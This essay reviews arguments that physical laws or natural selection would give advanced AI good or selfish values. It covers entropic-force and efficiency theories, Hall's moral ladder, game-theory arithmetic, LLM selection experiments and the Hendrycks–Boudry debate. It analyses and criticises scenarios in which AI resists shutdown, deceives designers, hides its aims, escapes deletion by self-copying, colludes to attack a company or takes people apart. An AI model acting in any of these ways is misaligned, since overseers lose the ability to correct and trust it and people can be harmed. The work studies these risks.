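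Another problem is that a network can benefit from losing some of its members. Many cells die as an embryo develops, including those between its fingers, and the organism is better off without them. Smart holds that selection has always been about the success of the network, so humans might be discarded in the same way. He expects people to merge increasingly with the machines instead. His reader was not convinced, and thought the robots might equally well be a continuation of today's corporations, which the reader compared to paperclip maximisers.

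Smart admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". Testing his claim would require measuring the complexity of societies and their ethics separately, then checking whether the two rise together. Some facts already seem to count against it. Germany in the 1930s was one of the most scientifically and industrially advanced societies in the world. Modern food systems are far more complex than medieval ones, and they keep tens of billions of animals a year in conditions that many people find appalling. Smart can reply that he is describing a long-run average, but unless he specifies the period and what counts as ethical, no catastrophe would refute him. When a reader asked whether the theory would survive the collapse of our civilisation if a better one arose later, Smart replied that he did not expect climate change to cause a collapse.

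Smart and the founders of e/acc also disagree about where development is heading, although they are looking at the same few billion years of history. The founders want intelligence to spread through space and consume more energy. Smart believes that complex networks always turn inward, towards smaller and denser forms, and thinks it is a mistake to suppose we are headed for the stars.

### Keeping options open

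Freer and Wissner-Gross (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical account of intelligence itself. Their idea extends a force that physicists already know. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones, so random motion tends to tangle them. This is an entropic force, and it depends on how many arrangements are available now. Freer and Wissner-Gross defined one that depends on how many futures are available:

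F = T ∇S

Here S is the entropy of the paths that the system could follow over some fixed period. If P is the probability of a path, S is the sum of −P ln P over all the paths. Suppose a toy robot at one end of a table has eight equally likely paths. Then S is ln 8, or about 2.1. At the other end, near a corner, it has only two equally likely paths, and S is ln 2, or about 0.7. The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which S rises most steeply, so the force pushes the robot away from the corner. T sets how strong the push is.

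Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* reports that, in the simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre. A pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot swung up and balanced upside down. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, explains that the pendulum has a greater variety of possible motions from that position. Freer and Wissner-Gross also built versions of two tests that psychologists use on animals. In one, a disc used a smaller disc as a tool to free a third from a tube. In the other, which required cooperation, two discs pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach.

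These results come from adding the force to a simulation. A real pendulum hangs downwards because no such force acts on it. The simulations show that a system that moved so as to keep its futures varied would do some clever-looking things, but they do not show whether anything in nature works that way. *Comment* (2013) also raises a mathematical difficulty. If time advances in steps and random noise affects the system equally everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy, so the gradient is zero and there is no force. *Comment* adds that the account for continuous time is incomplete, because the entropy must then be measured relative to something that the original paper does not specify.

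Even if intelligence is a matter of keeping one's options open, an intelligent AI would not necessarily be cautious, avoid irreversible steps or leave the world and its people intact, because S counts only the futures of the system on which the force acts. Someone who buys every house on a street gains options but leaves fewer for neighbours who wanted to buy one. An off switch gives people more options and the AI fewer. So does a promise not to attack, because the agent that makes it gives up one of its possible futures.

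The simulated discs cooperated because neither could move the object alone. If one had been strong enough to pull the string by itself, nothing in the force would have made it wait for the other. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presents Wissner-Gross's theory as an explanation of how a superintelligence might come to dominate the world, and he does not seem to have offered it as a reassurance. Inside Science reported that in his theory the impulse to seize control comes first and produces the intelligence, which reverses the usual science-fiction plot of machines that become intelligent and then seek control.

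A designer could change the formula to count the futures open to people. That might be sensible to try, but it would be the designer's decision, not a consequence of physics. The new formula would also need correcting, because the number of options a person has, such as the directions someone lost in a desert can walk, is a poor guide to how good those options are.

### A physical theory of intelligence

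The most elaborate of these proposals, and the only one with a section on AI safety, is *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026). It defines intelligence as an efficiency, χ = W / I, where W is the work that an agent brings about in its environment and I is the amount of information it processes irreversibly, for example by erasing a memory. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat. Fagan extends this minimum to quantities other than heat and applies it to every irreversible step.

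Fagan's safety argument starts with a system that damages its own memory. To keep doing the same work, the system has to rebuild what it lost, and each rebuilt bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to I. A system that does 1,000 units of work and irreversibly processes 100 units of information has a χ of 10. If it destroys 50 bits that it needs and rebuilds them, I rises to about 135 and χ falls to about 7.4. Fagan concludes that intelligent systems are "dynamically heavily biased toward preserving their own internal metrics and predictive boundaries".

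The calculation is sound, but it only shows that a system which damages itself becomes less efficient. A car with flat tyres also uses more fuel, yet no law of physics keeps a car's tyres inflated. To draw conclusions about behaviour from efficiency, Fagan needs nature to favour efficient systems. He conjectures that where strong flows of energy meet obstacles, the structures that break down energy differences fastest tend to prevail over time, with intelligence as the means of getting past the obstacles. This resembles the e/acc premise but is more careful, and it needs evidence of its own.

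His argument protects only the system's own structures. Human bodies, cities and forests are part of its environment, where W is produced. W counts all the dissipation that the agent's action sets off, minus what would have happened anyway. Someone who drops a match in a dry forest releases an enormous amount of energy with very little thought, so by this measure the arson is extremely intelligent. Fagan has another version of W that counts only work relevant to a goal, but his theory does not specify what the goal should be.

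Fagan proposes protecting humans through "symbiotic coupling" between AI and people, like that between a host and its gut microbes, as well as through self-preservation. His definition uses a second ratio, κ, which is goal-directed work divided by the amount of information a system preserves. He calls κ "consciousness", but he means only this ratio. Two systems are symbiotic if connecting them does not lower κ for either and, over a long enough period, raises it for at least one.

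A rise in this ratio need not mean mutual benefit, because the ratio also rises when its denominator shrinks. A taxi driver who starts using satellite navigation may complete the same number of journeys while forgetting most of the streets, and the driver's κ would then go up. Fagan says that AI should not erode the mental structures of the people who use it, yet by his definition this erosion would be a success.

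Nothing in Fagan's theory makes symbiosis happen; he treats it as an aim for designers. Systems that fail to preserve themselves will break down, so he sees the harder danger in highly intelligent systems that succeed. Their safety, he writes, depends entirely on whether symbiotic coupling constrains them or power becomes concentrated in a single system. He also proposes upper limits on how much work an AI does and how much information it processes. But he conjectures that intelligent systems tend to increase the flow of energy as far as their circumstances allow, so somebody would have to hold them to those limits. His argument for self-preservation suggests that they would be good at recovering from such interference.

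### Tegmark's challenge

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark asked whether anyone can state a final goal for a superintelligent AI that is both definable in physical terms and desirable. He could not find one.

He wanted a physical definition because an AI that learns more about the world may discover that its goal makes no sense. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing, but once it fully understands human consciousness, it finds that there are no souls. A goal such as "make human life more meaningful" might also turn out to be undefined. Goals stated in terms of energy, entropy or the positions of particles would stay well defined however much the AI learned.

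Such goals are bad ones. Maximising entropy eventually leads to a uniform universe where nothing happens. Tegmark also considers causal entropy (the quantity in Freer and Wissner-Gross's formula), the accuracy of the AI's predictions, the computing capacity of the universe and the total amount of consciousness. Consciousness seems the most promising, but he asks whether ten billion people in unbearable pain would be better than nine billion happy ones. Fagan's χ would be a new candidate, but the forest fire example rules it out. Smart, by contrast, describes a more ethical and empathic universe, which almost everyone would welcome, but he has not defined the network or the goodness in terms that a physicist could measure.

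Tegmark also makes an argument that applies to any physical quantity. Humans are a product of evolutionary accidents, and there is no reason to think that a human body is the best arrangement of its atoms for any purpose that physics can define. For example, 70 kilograms of processors will have more computing capacity than a 70-kilogram person. A superintelligent AI maximizing any such quantity could therefore get more of it by taking people apart.

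This suggests that faithfully following the will of the universe would make an AI dangerous, which is a stronger objection than saying that this will is an unreliable guide. The e/acc founders partly accept the point, since they call attachment to the human form "overly restrictive".

Tegmark says only that nobody has yet identified a suitable goal, so his case is not a proof. His further argument assumes that the AI will maximise something. An AI that aimed to keep the climate within a certain range, and then stopped, would have less reason to take people's atoms. A goal probably doesn't need to be defined in terms of particles, either. People use words like "fair" and "cruel" with reasonable consistency, although nobody can define them that way, and an AI might learn to use them from examples as people do. But its values would then depend on which examples its builders chose, whereas these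 arguments were supposed to show that the nature of the universe would determine them.

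## The argument that natural selection produces moral machines

An AI's values could also come from competition, without anyone choosing them. If AIs compete and the successful ones leave more successors, natural selection will shape what later AIs are like. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, argued between 2000 and 2011 that this process would eventually make machines more moral than people. (The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects it to make them selfish.)

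### Hall's moral ladder

*Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000) starts from human morality. Hall thinks people learn moral rules much as they learn grammar, by absorbing them from those around them, and that evolution has given them brains suited to learning both. The rules differ between cultures, and a society with better rules tends to grow, conquer its neighbours or be copied by them, so those rules spread over many generations. Some of them make people act against their own interests and common sense. For example, a taboo on farming a field in every seventh year would keep the soil fertile even if the villagers knew nothing about soil. Hall concludes that moral codes can be "smarter than the people are".

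In a 2006 lecture with the same title, Hall turned to machines that redesign themselves. He divides an AI into a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a utility function, which ranks those results. The AI can improve its world model by checking predictions against events. It has no such way to improve its utility function, because it can only judge a new one by the old one. Yet as the AI learns more, the concepts in its old utility function may stop making sense. Hall therefore wants designers to look for "invariants", traits that a mind would keep however often it redesigned itself. He uses the two-part model again in *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011), where he argues that an agent without consistent preferences could be ruined by a series of voluntary trades.

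So far, engineers have decided which designs to copy, so Hall says the main pressure on machines has been to work better. He expects this to change when AIs help to design their successors. An AI that tries to get its own ideas into the next generation will then have an advantage over one that doesn't, so selection will favour self-interest.

Hall does not find this alarming, because he thinks self-interest can lead to morality. His evidence comes from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 between computer programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. Programs that scored well became more common, and over time cooperative ones took over. According to Hall, the program that emerges from a population is often slightly nicer than the average. Nice programs find each other and cooperate while the rest keep cheating.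 Once they have taken over, a still nicer program can repeat the process. The later programs would be "eaten alive" in the original population, so niceness has to increase one step at a time, which Hall calls the "moral ladder". An AI that understood the ladder could skip the trial and error and look for trustworthy partners immediately. Hall predicted that within 50 years AIs would be "essentially the only really moral creatures".

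Selection can change how AI agents behave. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. Every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using reworded instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid for the length of their output, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents knew nothing about the payments and received no feedback. Rewording alone does not explain the fall, because in a control group where agents were removed at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that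 was not statistically significant.

This is a problem for Hall's claim that machines come under pressure to work better as long as people select them. Selection favors whatever people pay for, and in the second market they paid for short answers. Whether selection produces moral machines likewise depends on whether people pay for moral behavior.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose that in each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (cheat). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

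If they may meet again, a player who defects now can suffer for it later. Let δ be the chance of another round after the current one. Suppose your partner uses permanent retaliation, known as "grim trigger": cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. If you always cooperate, you can expect a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If you defect from the start, you get 5 once and 1 in every later round:

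5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If you defect, you gain 2 now and lose 2 in every later round, so there is no net gain if you expect at least one later round on average.

Tit-for-tat, the most famous strategy from Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. It is more forgiving than grim trigger, and this makes it easier to exploit. You can defect, accept one round of punishment while you cooperate, and then defect again. Your payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which add up to 5 / (1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when

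3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 / (1 − δ²), so 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ ≥ 2/3

Permanent defection earns the same total against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so it no longer beats steady cooperation once δ reaches 0.5. Alternating between defection and cooperation beats steady cooperation until δ reaches 2/3, so 2/3 is the threshold that matters. If δ is 0.6, steady cooperation earns 7.5, permanent defection earns 6.5 and alternating earns about 7.8.

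The same arithmetic shows how a population might get onto Hall's ladder. Suppose everyone defects all the time and a few players switch to tit-for-tat. If δ is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each from a match, while two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. If players are matched at random, tit-for-tat does better on average once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. If δ is 0.6, it has to make up more than half.

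These results show when cooperation can last, but not that it will arise. If everyone else always defects, you do best to defect too, however high δ is. Unfair arrangements can also last. Suppose one player cooperates every time while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, and each threatens to defect forever if the other breaks the pattern. The first averages 1.5 per round and the second 4. If δ is 0.9, neither can gain by breaking the pattern, because even the exploited player does better than the 1 per round they would get from mutual defection. Humans and AIs could settle into something similar, with AIs getting most of the benefit and neither side having a reason to stop.

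Cooperation can also break down after it has evolved. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, note that researchers have made conflicting claims about whether strategies like tit-for-tat are evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that no rare rival can spread through a population that uses them. One difficulty is that players who cooperate unconditionally do just as well as tit-for-tat when nobody is defecting, so they may become common by chance, and then a defector can exploit them.

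The game gives little support to the idea that selection will make machines more moral than humans. Its progression ends when everyone cooperates, and many people already keep their agreements with partners they expect to meet again. The game includes nothing like compassion for someone who has nothing to offer.

### Repeated meetings, recognisable partners and visible defection

Retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the players are likely to meet again, can recognise each other and can tell when someone has defected. Recent experiments with language models show what can happen when each condition is weakened.

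In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used the payoffs above and varied δ, the chance of another round. They entered two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, against ten standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each tournament started with two copies of each player, 24 in all, and had five phases. Players that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. When δ was 0.75, which is above both thresholds, Gemini cooperated 77% of the time and GPT-4o mini 87%, and no player gained or lost a copy. When δ was 0.25, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and had died out by the third phase. The eight other survivors all used a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that are now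 old, so the exact figures mean little, but the overall pattern is the one the thresholds predict.

People and AIs now meet repeatedly, and a company can retrain or withdraw a model that behaves badly. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall adds that AIs may live forever, which "is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". But a long life does not guarantee a high δ, the chance of meeting the same partner again. An AI that expects not to need people in ten years has a short future with them, even if it will last for a million years. An AI that could overpower people could also decide whether there was another round. Hall concedes that large differences in ability could "negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism".

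He also argues that the strong will always gain by trading with the weak, a result economists call comparative advantage. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four "doohickeys" in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. If you want eight doohickeys, you can make them in two hours and make 48 widgets in the other six hours of your working day. Or you can make 64 widgets and trade 12 of them for eight of Joe's doohickeys, which leaves you with 52. Joe gains too, because he gets 12 widgets for eight hours' work, and making them himself would have taken 12 hours.

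The calculation is correct, but it compares trading with Joe only to leaving him alone. If you could take over his workshop and run it with a copy of yourself, you would gain 64 widgets a day instead of four. AIs can be copied, so they might have this option.

Partners in the prisoner's dilemma also have to recognise each other. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested games in which players cannot do this. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed a strategy written by one of three language models. The model was told to write a strategy that either served the group or was selfish. One game doubled the players' contributions and divided the total equally, so a player in a group of 64 got back only about 3% of their own contribution. The other games involved preventing a disaster and sharing a limited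 resource. Players could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. Between games, users tended to copy the model and attitude of those who were doing better.

In groups of 64, selfish strategies dominated all three games. Welfare (the players' total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible result to the best) ended at 4%, 23% and 15%. In groups of four, it reached 65%, 57% and 91%. Willis and colleagues think the smaller groups probably did better because some of them consisted entirely of cooperators, who then outscored players in other groups and were copied. The players were anonymous in every group, so the experiment does not show how much recognising each other would have helped.

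A self-improving AI would be hard for people to recognise. It could run copies of itself under different names, and its successor might keep its name but not its values. Hall proposes that AIs prove their trustworthiness by publishing the code of their utility functions. Present language models don't have a separate utility function to publish, and whatever goals they have are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Hall admits that his two-part model is a simplification that does not describe real minds. If future AIs find a way to inspect each other's goals, humans will still be unable to offer their own, and the AIs might then form groups based on mutual trust and leave people out.

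The third condition, that defection is visible, fails if players cannot tell cheating from accidents. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four newer models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. In populations of 12 agents, more successful agents were more likely to be copied, and each run continued until all the agents shared one attitude. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

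Errors removed most of this advantage. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, aggression took over in 12% to 65% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. When 10% of moves were also reversed at random, it took over in 52% to 77% of runs. If selection had made no difference, the figure would have been 67%, because two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive.

People will often be unable to tell whether an AI has defected. They may never find a flaw hidden in a million lines of code, or they may find it and take it for an honest mistake. The more capable AI becomes, the harder its work will be for humans to check. Hall expects cheating to become riskier for the cheater as the number of intelligent observers grows. He may be right, but AI observers will protect people only if they report what they see.

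### Whether selection has time to work

Hall considers letting AIs evolve consciences on their own. He thinks this would succeed in the long run, but only after most AI societies had died off because they wasted too much time fighting each other. "Personally I don't want to wait," he writes. People would also have to survive the wars between those societies. He therefore advises building AIs with consciences from the start, which means the result still depends on the builders.

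Selection also needs competitors. In the 2000 paper, Hall suggests that moral codes decay in a dominant culture because no rival punishes its mistakes. The same could happen to a single AI that got far ahead of the others. He later argued that such a lead was unlikely, since about ten years would pass between the first AIs capable of general self-improvement and AIs significantly more capable than humans. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers", not programmers or computer scientists. But AIs are already leading some of the research at Anthropic. This weakens one of his reasons for thinking that no AI will dominate, though it doesn't show that one will.

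If people do build in a conscience, it has to survive self-improvement. Hall addresses this in his lecture with a list of invariants: love of knowledge, self-interest, an understanding of the moral ladder, the ability to prove oneself trustworthy, and a long planning horizon. He illustrates the last with early chess programs, which would take a pawn with their queen because they did not look far enough ahead to see that they would lose the queen on the next move.

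An AI would probably keep these traits because they are useful for almost any purpose, but that also means they do little to make it good. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would benefit from knowledge, foresight and a reputation for keeping its word too. To be good, an AI would need to keep caring about people for their own sake, and Hall gives no comparable reason why that would be an invariant.

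### Cooperation within a group and goodness to outsiders

In the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name, the police question two suspects separately. The suspects cooperate by staying silent, and if both do, they get off lightly. Their cooperation does nothing for the person they robbed. Whaling crews also had to trust each other with their lives, but this did not benefit the whales. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, describes a present-day case in which many AI agents at OpenAI cooperated over several days to attack another company.

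In Hall's own account of how morality evolved, a good moral code helps a society partly by making it "militarily powerful". He also notes that for much of human history people lived in tribes of a few hundred that were more or less constantly at war, and that our nearest relatives were exterminated as *Homo sapiens* spread across the globe. The selection that made people loyal to their own tribe may also have made them dangerous to outsiders.

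Hall replies that human genes have hardly changed since then, while human conduct has greatly improved. He credits better ideas, and thinks AIs will be able to learn from them more fully than people can. His view has some support, since many people now care about strangers in distant countries who could never repay them. But if better ideas caused the improvement, the ideas an AI learns and accepts matter more than the selection it undergoes. Hall also sees pressure for groups to merge their moral codes, because trade and security benefit both, but he says this pressure operates when competition for resources is not too great. An expanding population of AIs might compete with humans for land and energy.

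Hall's scenario is optimistic, but he writes that if AIs become much more honest and caring than people, they "might refuse to deal with us, and we would deserve it". He hopes that people will learn from the machines and become worthy of their company.

### Voss's critique

Hall's 2000 paper concludes that people have a duty to create machines that are morally better than themselves if they can. In a short response, *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, the AI researcher Peter Voss accused Hall of confusing description with prescription and said he had neither clearly defined nor justified his underlying goal of "group dynamism".

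Most of Hall's theory describes which moral codes spread and why. But he also says that the general good "is the fitness or dynamism of the society", which is a normative claim that does not follow from the rest. By this standard he judges, for example, that it is probably moral for corporations to exist, because Western societies that had them were more dynamic than others. The writer Stefan Pernar later explicitly defined good in terms of fitness.

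By the same reasoning, slavery would have been good wherever it made a society stronger. Hall notes that slavery was historically common and cites it when discussing "clearly viable codes", but he does not seem to think it was good. He grew up in Mississippi in the 1960s and describes the widening of moral concern there as a valuable advance. He does not say it was valuable because it made Mississippi more dynamic, and it would have been valuable even if it had not.

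"Dynamism" is also vague. A society can become richer while its population shrinks, or gain military power while its ideas lose their appeal, and Hall does not say how to weigh these changes against each other. His standard does not require a society to contain any people, and one made up entirely of machines might be the most dynamic of all.

Hall does not seem to have published a reply, but his paper suggests one. He writes that if we have any duty to the future, for instance to preserve knowledge or the biosphere, our moral superiors would look after these things better than we can. This argument avoids inferring values from facts, because it starts from things people already value. However, it works only if the machines are our moral superiors. If "superior" means that their societies are more dynamic, the machines may have no interest in preserving what we value. If it means that they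 are kinder and more honest towards everyone, Hall still has to show that selection would produce such machines.

Voss also objected to the way Hall's paper condemned self-interest. By 2006 Hall viewed self-interest more favorably, arguing that a community can reward and punish a self-interested AI. But this changes his argument, because in 2000 he valued a conscience for making people do the right thing against their own interests, whereas an AI on the moral ladder does the right thing only as long as it benefits.

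## The argument that natural selection produces selfish machines

Hall's moral ladder assumes that competition between AIs will shape their values. Hendrycks (2023) makes the same assumption in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* but reaches the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, expects the most influential AIs to deceive people, seek power and care little about human interests, even if nobody designs them that way.

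### The conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population that has

- variation: individuals differ from one another;
- inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones;
- differential success: some variants leave more copies than others.

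These conditions do not mention genes or bodies, so they can apply to software. For example, Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome and other browsers, and Microsoft then built its successor, Edge, on the technology behind Chrome. AI development also meets them, because companies build different models and reuse designs, data and code from earlier ones, and customers adopt some models far more widely than others.

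Suppose that two variants of an AI assistant, A and B, are equally common, and that people copy A 1.2 times as often as B. After n generations, A's share of the population is

1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 1)

A's share is about 55% after one generation and 86% after ten. If only one assistant in a thousand is an A at the start, A needs 38 generations to reach half of the population.

The formula works the same way whatever A is like. Assistants like A take over if A is more honest than B and buyers reward honesty, and they take over just as fast if A is more flattering and users enjoy it. Lewontin's conditions therefore imply that the population will change, but predicting how requires knowing who is selecting and for what.

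### Why Hendrycks expects selfishness

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of a person. So is an AI that helps other AIs but not humans, because AIs have more information in common with each other than with humans. This definition is broad enough to include a tractor that replaces farm workers, so Hendrycks needs further arguments to show that selfish AIs would be dangerous.

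He gives several examples of how selection could favour selfish AIs. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its own agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. And when people reward an AI for correct answers, they are rewarding answers they believe are correct, which favours AIs that tell people what they want to hear.

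How well these arguments work depends on how often people catch the offenders, because selection favours misconduct only when its advantage outweighs the risk of discovery. Suppose customers copy the lawbreaking agent 1.2 times as often as the honest one, but regulators find and remove a fraction c of the lawbreakers in each generation. The lawbreakers' relative success is then 1.2 × (1 − c), which is less than 1 if c is more than one-sixth. If customers copied the lawbreaking agent three times as often, c would have to be more than two-thirds.

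Animals sometimes evolve to help each other, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would lead AIs to help people. Returning favours benefits animals that need each other, but advanced AIs might need nothing from us. Animals also help relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but groups made up only of AIs might do better than groups that include humans.

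### Whether only the goal of survival can last

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas argues that the orthogonality thesis fails because of natural selection. On his view, people can give a very intelligent machine any goal, but in the long run only the goal of continuing to exist will survive. He imagines several superintelligent machines that make paperclips. An error causes one of them to care only about continuing to exist. It no longer spends resources on paperclips, so it eventually displaces the others.

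This could take a long time. If giving up paperclips provides an advantage of 1% per generation, and one machine in a million gives them up, its descendants would need nearly 1,400 generations to make up half the population. It might also never happen. A paperclip maximiser with enough foresight would realise that it was in a competition and put off making paperclips until it had won. Until then, it would behave exactly like a machine that cared only about existing, so selection could not favour one over the other.

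Berglas also assumes that evolution gives living things the goal of existing. It mostly gives them more specific goals that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, such as food and sex. Many people, for example, desire sex but use contraception. Even if he is right about what would happen after a long competition, the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely to last.

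Berglas thinks selection will not make AIs kind. An AI would have no children to love, he argues, and little need for allies, since it could run copies of its own mind on its rivals' computers. But he accepts that while people control AIs, the ones that survive will be those people find useful, much as farmers keep fast horses and fat pigs. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on a similar comparison.

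### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more offspring than others. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing, so many breeds are gentle.

Critics accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes breeding, to argue that natural selection applies to AI, but his examples of it producing selfishness come from the wild, such as lions that kill cubs fathered by their rivals. The objection is serious because the behavior of wild lions is weak evidence of what breeders will produce.

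Boudry and Friederich adopt the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical Darwinian processes, variations are small and unplanned, and individuals inherit only from their parents. AI engineers, however, make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors. Most importantly, they choose which systems to keep. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats, most of which choose their own mates, are only partly domesticated. AI now leads some of the research on its own successors, but companies still decide which models to release.

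A domesticated AI is not necessarily a safe one. Some people breed dogs to fight, and armies may develop AIs to kill. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers, Boudry (2025) adds that even a hostile government would not want weapons that pursued their own aims. He also admits that breeding has limits. After thousands of years, dogs still bite and cattle still resist slaughter, because breeders have not completely removed their wild ancestors' instincts. AIs have no wild ancestors, which might make them easier to domesticate. But language models learn from text written by humans, who do have wild ancestors, and may pick up some human vices that way.

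Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix, where he argues that competition limits what breeders can choose. If a company refuses to build a ruthless but profitable AI, another will build it and take the first company's customers. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing natural from artificial selection and regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

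Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed. Nuclear power has also become very safe, partly because of strict regulation. But airline passengers have an especially strong reason to choose safe airlines, because they die in crashes. A company that buys an AI agent may profit when the agent deceives other people. Its choices would then select for deception, unless the law made it pay for the damage.

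Breeders can also get traits they did not choose. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues where agents paid for the length of their output, accuracy collapsed even though a wrong answer earned no more than a right one. Agents that wrote less were also less accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 between length and accuracy across all 1,751 agents in the study. In eight of the ten runs of this market, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Wrong sums are easy to notice, but if more persistent AIs also tended to ignore rules, breeders who selected for persistence might not find out until much later.

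Boudry and Friederich accept that modern AI is opaque, but they note that living things were also opaque to breeders, who worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The breeders generally got what they wanted, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

An intelligent AI might also work out what its designers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument risks being circular, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had them. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. But the first deceptive AI could arise by accident during training. If the designers then removed the AIs that deceived them clumsily and missed the skilful ones, they would be selecting for skill at deception.

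Boudry and Friederich say that the comparison with domestication would fail if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. If the copies varied, blind selection could take over. This could happen accidentally or deliberately. They cite a story by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army builds a robot factory inside a walled jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory, with the winners getting to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the results of a case like this could be disastrous.

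### Evolvable AI

Evolutionary biologists have recently joined this debate. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in April 2026 warning that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the three distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction and set the selection criteria, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control.

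TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports the experts' claim that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AIs will select for the ability to escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a company deletes 99% of the unauthorised copies of an AI. The next generation will be harder to delete if the remaining 1% survived because they were better at hiding and they pass this on, but not if they survived by luck. The argument also requires some copies to escape in the first place.

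Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another parallel with bacteria, which can acquire resistance genes from quite different lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. Müller and his co-authors think a language model could similarly predict which abilities it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. Boudry and Friederich cite this kind of borrowing as a reason to consider AI evolution less Darwinian, but it may still be faster and harder to control.

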